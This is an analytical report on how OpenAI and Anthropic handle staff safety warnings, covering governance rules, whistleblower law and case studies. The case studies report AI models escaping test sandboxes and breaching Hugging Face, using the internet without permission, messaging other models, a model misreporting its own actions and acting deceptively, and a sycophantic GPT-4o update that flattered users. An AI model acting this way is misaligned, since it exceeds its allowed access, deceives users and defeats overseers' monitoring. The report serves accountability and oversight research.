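| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Can safety advisers block a release? | Only the officer, by withholding approval | No |
| When the board can step in | Must approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals | May reverse any decision |
| What other staff can see | Nearly all of the Risk Report | A summary, on request |
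| Who takes reports of a breach | The officer, another executive or, if the officer is involved, a director | A manager, the compliance team or an anonymous line |

Under OpenAI's rules, leadership has the final say on a launch and can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster." Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who opposes several launches therefore needs the people who wanted those launches to reappoint them. The group also aims to recommend measures that disrupt a launch as little as possible while still reducing the risk, so a member who wants to postpone the whole launch would first have to explain why a smaller step wouldn't be enough.

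Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a stronger position because the job includes approving deployment decisions. But the officer is an employee, and the policy doesn't cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The testers who produced the finding have no power to approve deployment decisions at either company.

OpenAI's framework has also fallen behind its models. In April 2025 the company wrote that it had no models with critical capabilities and expected to update the framework before it had one. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published its statement on Astra, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the same day.

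### How twelve companies' frameworks score

Most other developers have written down less about who may challenge a decision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave reasons and supporting quotations for each score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

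The criteria on risk governance cover board oversight, internal audit and people who can advise and challenge management. The median score for governance was 20%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For governance, the ceiling was 75%, compared with 39% for analysing and evaluating risks. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, and steps such as appointing a risk officer don't require new tests.

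Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest for having a dedicated executive risk officer, at 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues often found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development.

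These scores rate documents, so a company can score zero for a role that exists but doesn't appear in its framework. OpenAI, for example, mentioned a head of preparedness and a chief compliance officer in its May 2026 governance framework. The scores record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by a group that included three of the same researchers. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the assessment, so its 34% may no longer be right.

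### What reaches the board

A tester who thinks a "low" rating is wrong can object in writing during Anthropic's internal review. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust should see the objection without further escalation, though normally only after the executives have decided. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, so quite a few people could notice if it left out an important objection.

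Anthropic's board also gets a quarterly update on every report of a possible breach, including those the company could not substantiate. The company must tell the board promptly if it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk.

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, can demand reports and review decisions. But the framework doesn't require leadership to send the committee each recommendation it rejects, so the directors have to know what to ask for. Expertise may help them with that, and the OpenAI Foundation has added Paul Christiano, who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to the committee.

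OpenAI's directors are also supposed to ignore shareholders' profits when they decide about safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained that promise when they let OpenAI restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which considers it the most important of 20 concessions. The promise should make directors freer to vote for a costly delay. But it covers only directors, and the final say on most releases belongs to the chief executive or a delegate who may not be a director.

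### Reporting a concern inside the company

An employee who can't persuade a manager has other routes at both companies. What happens next depends on how the company classifies the complaint.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking laws or company rules, including intentionally breaking the rules on AI safety. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. An investigator then collects documents and interviews people, and the employee should normally hear back within 30 days. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that a product could cause harm. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss these concerns as part of their normal work, but staff can also go to the compliance team or use an anonymous line.

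When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team works with experts on the subject to check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It doesn't open a formal investigation. After the check, the team can pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it.

Suppose the company launching the file-tidying agent has this policy, and a tester discovers that the executives never saw the 3-in-1,000 result. The compliance team could get it to them, which nobody managed to do with Thiokol's written advice against launching Challenger in the cold. But if the executives had read the result and approved the launch anyway, the policy would offer the tester little, because the team could close the case without anyone deciding whether the tester was right.

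Safety concerns and misconduct also overlap. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but an intentional breach of a safety policy is misconduct. A tester who finds that a team skipped a required evaluation may not know whether anyone meant to skip it. Naming the rule and asking for an investigation would help, because only a misconduct report leads to one.

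OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle treatment such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That exception is hard to avoid, since an employee who performs badly can also report a real danger. It still leaves room for the doubt that Morrison and Milliken describe, in which colleagues see a critic miss a promotion and suspect that the criticism was the reason.

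Anthropic employees can raise possible breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name, and at least one of the executives they can choose to contact does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In March 2026 the company posted new rules that let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). This should help people who have noticed something odd but aren't ready to accuse anyone.

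An employee can use this process only if the company may have broken a rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has kept its own plans separate from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace of development. It also calls the goals in its safety roadmap public targets, not "hard commitments". An employee who thinks the company is moving too fast therefore probably has fewer clear breaches to report than before.

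### Outside reviewers

Anthropic also plans to let outsiders criticise its Risk Reports. It must do so when a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out information a reasonable safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers.

Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must keep confidential details secret but are otherwise free to publish what they think, including concerns about how Anthropic treated them. This gives a tester a possible ally who doesn't depend on the company for promotion. However, Anthropic sends reviewers the report up to a week after it goes to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so they may comment after a launch. Anthropic says it may later require the external review to finish before the board's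 review.

OpenAI's written policies give it more freedom. Under the Preparedness Framework, it brings in outside testers if it considers them necessary and they are available. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may" seek outside opinions to help the Safety Advisory Group judge a planned deployment.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

A reporting channel only helps people who know about it and aren't afraid to use it. For the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), companies answered questions about their own arrangements. OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy, Anthropic and xAI had unpublished ones, and the developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic has since published on its website its rules for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but these cover only part of what an employee might want to report.

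There is little survey evidence on what staff think of these channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which wants companies to publish their policies, says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust those policies. "Many" could mean anything from a fifth of employees to nearly all. The group is also likely to hear most from people who have had trouble.

A good survey would be fairly cheap. If an independent researcher asked 400 randomly chosen employees and all of them answered, the result would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. A survey of volunteers would be less reliable, however many took part. For example, if half of a company's 1,000 safety and research staff distrusted the reporting channel, and 40% of them answered but only 20% of the others did, the researcher would get 200 answers from people who distrust the channel and 100 from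 people who trust it. The survey would then show two-thirds of staff distrusting the channel, when the true figure is half. If distrustful staff were instead less likely to answer because they feared the company could identify them, the survey would understate distrust.

Employees' distrust of internal reporting might be reasonable. AIWI points out that internal policies usually give American employees no rights they can enforce in court. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI takes this as a sign that reporting inside the company may increase the risk of retaliation.

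The share of retaliation cases that involve internal reports can't by itself show that reporting internally is riskier, because it depends on how many people report internally. Suppose 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers report inside their company and 50 go outside. If 90 of the internal group and 10 of the outside group suffer retaliation, the rates are about 9% (90 ÷ 950) and 20% (10 ÷ 50). Reporting internally would be safer even though it accounts for nine in ten retaliation cases.

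### What California's law adds

Employees can go to the authorities if their company doesn't address their concerns. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

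California already protected employees who reported breaches of the law, and SB 53 adds legal requirements that AI companies could breach. A large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken any of these rules can report it to the state.

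OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and its Preparedness Framework to set out its own approach, which sometimes goes further than the law requires. An employee who reports that the company broke a commitment found only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore not be reporting a breach of SB 53. Vague wording also makes a breach hard to show, because the company may have said only that it might consider doing something.

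Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents also have the right to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Most safety testers would probably qualify, although a court may have to decide how broadly the definition applies. The right generally does not extend to contractors, whom companies often hire to attack a model before release.

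Such a report must describe a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. If each of the file-tidying agent's 600 daily unauthorised actions caused $5,000 of damage, the total would pass $1 billion within a year (600 × 365 × $5,000). But no single incident would come close to that amount, so the tester couldn't report the problem as a catastrophic risk.

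A tester who does qualify can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a responsible colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include journalists. The attorney general's office runs a hotline and refers calls to the appropriate agency, but it has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law. Companies send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to make them change anything. Reporting a dangerous launch may therefore create a record of the concern without stopping the launch.

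SB 53 may do more good inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for these staff, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell the board every quarter what staff disclosed and how the company responded. Managers will find it harder to ignore a warning if they have to explain every month what they have done about it.

Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, and the law shifts the burden of proof towards the employer. That is probably a stronger deterrent than the state's fine of at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every 11 minutes. Employees may use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but they can sue over retaliation only if they had reasonable cause to believe it. Someone with a sincere hunch but no test results could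 therefore make a proper report, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated. Keeping a dated copy of the evidence inside the company's systems would make that less likely.

### Europe and the US Congress

According to the appendix to OpenAI's reporting policy, European law, where it applies, also protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former employees. They can report to national or EU authorities. In limited circumstances they can also go public, for example if an authority took no appropriate action in time or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* (2026) adds that Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has protected AI whistleblowers since August 2026.

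OpenAI has put the board of its Irish subsidiary in charge of overseeing these risks for EU purposes. European employees can therefore identify the directors who are legally responsible, though the people who decide on a release may be in San Francisco.

In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025. In January 2026, Longterm Wiki still described it as a bill introduced to fill serious gaps in existing law. Without such a federal law, protection depends largely on where the employee works and whether the concern falls under an existing agency's authority. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission might take up a false statement to investors, but it has no particular reason to investigate whether a model can break out of a sandbox.

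### What the documents leave out

A company can change who carries out a rule without changing the rule. In 2026 OpenAI split up the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and gave biology and hacking to separate senior staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. The April 2025 framework still required a report on each covered model's capabilities to go to the Safety Advisory Group, so someone who read only that document would not know about the change. Specialists may write better reports on their own subjects, but there may be nobody responsible for a danger that falls between two subjects.

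Companies also break their own rules in small ways that outsiders would not notice. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques out of some tests, which can make a model look less capable than it is. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it changed the required interval between evaluations from three months to six. The admission is to its credit, but the company itself found the breach, decided how serious it was and then relaxed the rule. Anthropic has since promised to commission an outside check about once a year. The check will cover whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

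Companies could publish how many concerns staff raised, how long each took to reach someone who could act on it, and how many changed a release. The number of concerns alone would be hard to interpret, but long delays would clearly be bad. A board could also test the reporting channel by having a tester submit a realistic concern about an old model, without warning the people who handle reports. If that concern took five weeks to reach an executive, a tester would know to try another route when a launch was three weeks away.

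## Cases in which companies overruled or heeded internal warnings

Between April 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI went ahead with its plans at least three times after some of its staff had raised doubts, and stopped work at least three times because of something its staff or monitoring systems had found. Anthropic has mentioned delaying a model for security reasons. The evidence varies in quality. OpenAI wrote up one case itself, much of what is known about another comes from leaked emails, and some details of a third come from lawyers who are suing the company.

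### Emails about unmonitored tests

Months before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

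In July, models taking a hacking test got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors it used in its investigation after it knew what to look for.

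An earlier alert might have changed little, because OpenAI kept testing despite several signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw a model use the internet without permission and exchange messages with other models. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have found the alert easy to explain, since the test required the models to hack.

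A service that the models had been misusing crashed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the models were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the crash either did not know what the other team had seen in May or did not understand what it meant. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

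Employees told The New York Times that the emails were part of a pattern in which managers had brushed aside concerns about testing for months or acted on them too slowly. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The employees spoke anonymously and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the emails. The reporters don't name the executives who replied. It is also unclear whether the emails mentioned the hacking tests specifically, and a general worry about monitoring is easy to match to whatever goes wrong later.

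### An update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week after the launch, the company published its own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before OpenAI launched the update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them called it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Like the Challenger engineers, they lacked the data to support their concern, as OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Its other tests mostly looked good, and the company launched because the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. In its review, OpenAI called this decision "the wrong call".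 It had completed the rollout on a Friday, seen by Sunday that something was wrong and begun to withdraw the update on Monday.

The users' approval was weak evidence that the update had improved the model. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the update, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. It then relied partly on the same kind of rating when it tried the update with users. A model that has learnt to please people will do well in such a trial, even if it is only more flattering and no better.

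The testers' unease was weak evidence too. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, models often seem odd during development, and it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. If testers often feel uneasy about updates that are fine, many of their doubts will be false alarms.

A doubt of that kind can still justify a few days of checks. OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them and written a test based on those. It did something close to this after the launch. It then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them exactly and users seemed happy.

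### The Tumbler Ridge account

The third case concerned a user's account rather than a release. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before taking her own life, according to DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police.

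About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs, the Wall Street Journal reported. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) says the group itself decided against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management, and is the only one of these two accounts in which staff were overruled.

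Lawsuits filed in September 2026 claim that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The lawsuits also claim that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision and denied that public relations had played any part. A separate lawsuit by the province of British Columbia also claims that OpenAI went against its human reviewers' advice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

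After the attack, OpenAI said it had not alerted the police because the conversations did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat and it had not identified "credible or imminent planning", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). Some threshold for reporting is reasonable, because people also write crime fiction with ChatGPT, and reporting an innocent person to the police can harm them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, nevertheless apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, and the company has promised to report credible threats.

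Nobody can be sure that a report would have prevented the attack. The police had dealt with the attacker before over her mental health, and they might have acted on new information or only added it to a file. OpenAI's smaller step failed because she opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the attack.

### Two pauses

OpenAI also paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests did not cover. A limited number of employees had been using the model. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and improved its monitoring before it restored limited access. This is the company's own account, from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI published it on 20 July 2026, the day it found evidence linking its models to the Hugging Face breach and the day before it told the public about the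 link.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July after the breach, and in August it announced stronger isolation and wider monitoring. It paused training again in September, when a model in training got around its network restrictions on the 20th and put questions to a public chatbot. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, this was the first escape OpenAI had disclosed since the August improvements.

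This time the monitoring worked, but the response was slow. The system raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the 30-minute limit that OpenAI set in August for serious alerts applied here, staff missed it by about two hours.

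After stopping the one run, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and gave up on training the model that had escaped. It explained that its safety case, the argument for why the work was safe enough to do, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but the escape had shown that it could.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had its own AI agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. This is good evidence that the pause was worthwhile, because OpenAI knew of one gap when it stopped training and found several more.

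In the September pause, unlike the other cases, the first warning came from a machine, so no employee had to decide whether to upset a colleague by giving it. The two employees who had written to the executives months earlier had asked for better monitoring of this kind.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had exceeded its authority in tests and misreported what it had done. The model had shown more deception than its predecessors, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported. Astra was not the model that had escaped eight days before the cancellation.

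Jain did not give a score or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set the standard before it saw the results or decided afterwards that they were bad enough.

OpenAI was also under heavy political pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But there was commercial pressure to release the model. Anthropic launched a new model on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. OpenAI gave up something valuable by cancelling, but releasing a model that misreported its own actions three days after disclosing another escape would have looked reckless. The same test results might have had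 less influence on the decision in the spring.

A bad result doesn't always stop a release, even after a public incident. In August, OpenAI slowed work on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company voluntarily told the White House about the delay. On 3 September, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the critical level, but it still released the model early that month, within about a month of the slowdown. OpenAI may have trusted safeguards to prevent misuse of a dangerous skill, whereas the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was in how the model behaved with ordinary users.

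Cancelling the release dealt with only part of the problem. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that most of the incidents with rogue agents had happened in OpenAI's internal tests, not during customer use. Jain said OpenAI wants its development to be safe everywhere but sets an "extremely high bar" for what it ships. The company plans to train the same base model further for later versions of GPT-6. The two employees' emails were about testing, so their warning would apply to that work even if OpenAI never released another model.

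### Anthropic's delay

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026) that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model, the first and largest stage of its training, to allow for more security. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, doesn't name the model or give the date, length or cause of the delay.

Employees at both companies had told Mills that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, so Anthropic had a reason to mention a delay that put safety first. The delay may have followed a tester's warning, a failed security check or a routine plan. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind, so the delay may have been voluntary. Until the company publishes more, the case shows only that Anthropic says it has accepted a delay for security.

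### What separates the two groups

The table compares the six OpenAI decisions on three points that might explain them. It leaves out Anthropic's delay because too little is known about it.

| Case | Decision | Evidence at the time | Standard | OpenAI's role in the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored tests | Went ahead | A known gap in monitoring | None known | Not yet public |
| GPT-4o update | Launched | Testers' impressions | None for sycophancy | Not yet public |
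| Tumbler Ridge account | Did not tell police | The user's messages | Imminent threat | Not yet public |
| Access to long-task model | Paused | Failures during use | None known | Not yet public |
| September training | Paused | A confirmed escape | Safety case | Public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Test results | A bar with no published number | Public |

One possible explanation is that companies act on measured failures and overrule intuition. The GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra fit this well. Both models had behavioural faults, but the GPT-4o testers had an impression, while the GPT-6.1 Astra testers had results. The other cases fit less well. Executives could have checked whether the monitors were running on the tests without trusting anyone's intuition. After the alert of 27 June, responders found real misbehaviour but let the test continue.

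Outside researchers have also met resistance, even when they had proof. In July, the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Evidence seems to help, as the theory of checkable information predicts, but recipients still have to see it as a sign of danger.

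Set standards don't cleanly separate the warnings companies heeded from those they overruled either. A standard can help, as it did in the September pause. OpenAI had stated what had to be true for training to be safe, so continuing was hard to justify once that turned out to be false. In the Tumbler Ridge case, though, OpenAI cited its standard as the reason not to act. A threshold makes decisions more predictable, but if it is set too high, it will predictably lead to wrong decisions. It can also make it harder for a worried employee to argue for action, because the decision-maker can reply that the case doesn't qualify.

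Timing could explain OpenAI's decisions in five of the six cases. The company went ahead three times before the public knew about its part in the breach and stopped twice afterwards. The exception is the long-task model, because OpenAI had already paused and restored access to that model by 20 July. This is only one case, and it comes from the company's own account, but it shows that OpenAI could act on bad news without a scandal.

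A company may still neglect some warnings after a public incident. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Their report stalled until one of them, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the summer pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. It is unclear whether OpenAI made its September decisions by choice or because it had to, since it had new evidence and faced new pressure in the same month.

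A fourth explanation is that the outcome depended on who had to prove their case. When OpenAI kept testing without monitors, launched the GPT-4o update and did not call the police, its default was to carry on unless somebody proved that there was a serious danger. In the other three cases, it stopped and required evidence of safety before continuing. One practical step would be to agree before a test that the model will launch only if it passes. The product team would then have to address a tester's doubt, even a vague one, without the tester first having to prove a danger.

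However, anyone who proposes that explanation already knows how the cases turned out, and this makes it easier to find an explanation that fits. It also partly describes the decisions themselves, since a company that stops will naturally ask for evidence before it restarts. Even a perfect fit to six cases is weak evidence. A feature that is unrelated to the decisions and equally likely to be present or absent in each case would still separate the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in 32 (2 × 0.5⁶). Someone who tried ten such features would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one that did.

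The six cases also come from one company and aren't fully independent. After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI promised to block releases over deception, and that promise may have influenced its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. The breach led to the wider monitoring that detected the September escape.

### Which warnings become known

Reported cases are a poor sample of all warnings. When executives overrule a warning and people get hurt, reporters and lawyers look for the emails about it. The public rarely hears about warnings that executives overruled without harm, or about faults that engineers fixed after a tester warned them.

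Selective publicity can greatly distort the public's view of internal warnings. Suppose a company's staff give 100 warnings in a year, and 20 of them are correct, meaning that ignoring them would lead to serious harm. The public would hear about most of the correct warnings that the company overruled, but almost none of the others.

| | All warnings | Warnings the public hears about |
|---|---|---|
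| Right and overruled | 5 | 4 |
| Right and heeded | 15 | 1 |
| Wrong and overruled | 50 | 1 |
| Wrong and heeded | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 6 |

In this invented example, a newspaper reader would conclude that the executives overruled 80% of the warnings that were right (four of five), when they actually overruled 25% (five of 20). The reader would also conclude that 80% of overruled warnings turn out to be right, when the true share is 9% (five of 55). This kind of distortion will occur at any company if reporters cover disasters but not uneventful weeks.

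These executives still allowed five serious harms, some of which might have been cheap to prevent. The example shows only that readers can't tell from newspaper reports how often executives get such decisions wrong.

Reports can also miss correct warnings. OpenAI didn't know that its own models had attacked Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. It later searched its records and found dozens of other incidents, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If an employee had worried about any of these incidents in advance, nobody could have known at the time that the worry was justified.

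The public learns about heeded warnings mainly when a company announces them, and companies prefer to announce decisions that make them look careful. Heeded warnings are also hard to prove right, because acting on them prevents the outcome that would have tested them. For example, nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done with millions of users. The September pause is unusual because OpenAI kept looking for flaws after pausing, and found them.

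### How hindsight changes a warning

People who know about a disaster also tend to read earlier warnings as clearer than they were. The GPT-4o testers' remark that the update "felt" slightly off looks like an early diagnosis to readers who know the update was sycophantic. At the time, it could have meant that the tone was annoying, or nothing at all.

Hindsight matters even more in the Tumbler Ridge case, because readers now look at one account and know what its owner did. Suppose reviewers find 2,000 accounts a year that look as alarming as hers, and one of those users goes on to kill. A rule that reported that user would also give the police 1,999 other names. That might still be the right rule, especially if the police can check a name quickly and discreetly, but the choice is much harder than it looks from one file. No one can judge how clear this warning was until OpenAI publishes how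 many similar accounts it reviewed.

The executives who received the emails about monitoring have less of an excuse. Even if they didn't foresee the breach, two employees had told them that tests of increasingly capable models lacked proper monitoring. Their stated reason concerned the release date, and according to the Times, they didn't argue that the monitoring was adequate. A reasonable executive could have thought a breach unlikely and still asked what it would take to run the existing monitors on the tests. The on-call staff in June are harder to judge, because they may not have known what another team had seen in May.

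A company could measure the effect of hindsight on its own decisions by taking 50 old warnings from its files, some that turned out to be right and some that didn't, and removing anything that reveals the outcome. Reviewers who had not worked on those projects would then choose the ten that most deserved action. If most reviewers picked the emails about monitoring, those emails were clear enough when the executives received them. If they picked those emails no more often than the other warnings, replacing the executives would probably achieve less than giving staff a better way to explain which tests worried them and why.

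## What happened when AI company staff warned the public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Five days later the thread had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Staff who go public can reach voters, politicians and customers, and sometimes executives who have already heard the same worry in private. But they usually have to leave out confidential evidence, so they ask the public to trust them.

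### Warnings from 2023 to early 2026

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made the risk harder to dismiss as a worry of outsiders, but it included no specific proposal. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed a later open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

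Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's board set up a safety committee later that month, though the timing alone doesn't show that Leike's post was the reason.

The same month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. The Vox report had a clearer result than Leike's post, probably because Vox had the documents and OpenAI could fix the problem by changing a contract.

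In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter claiming a "right to warn". They asked AI companies to drop contract terms that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, to provide anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who go public after other routes fail. California's SB 53 later put some of these requests into law, but it does not protect staff who go to journalists.

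### Pacing the Frontier

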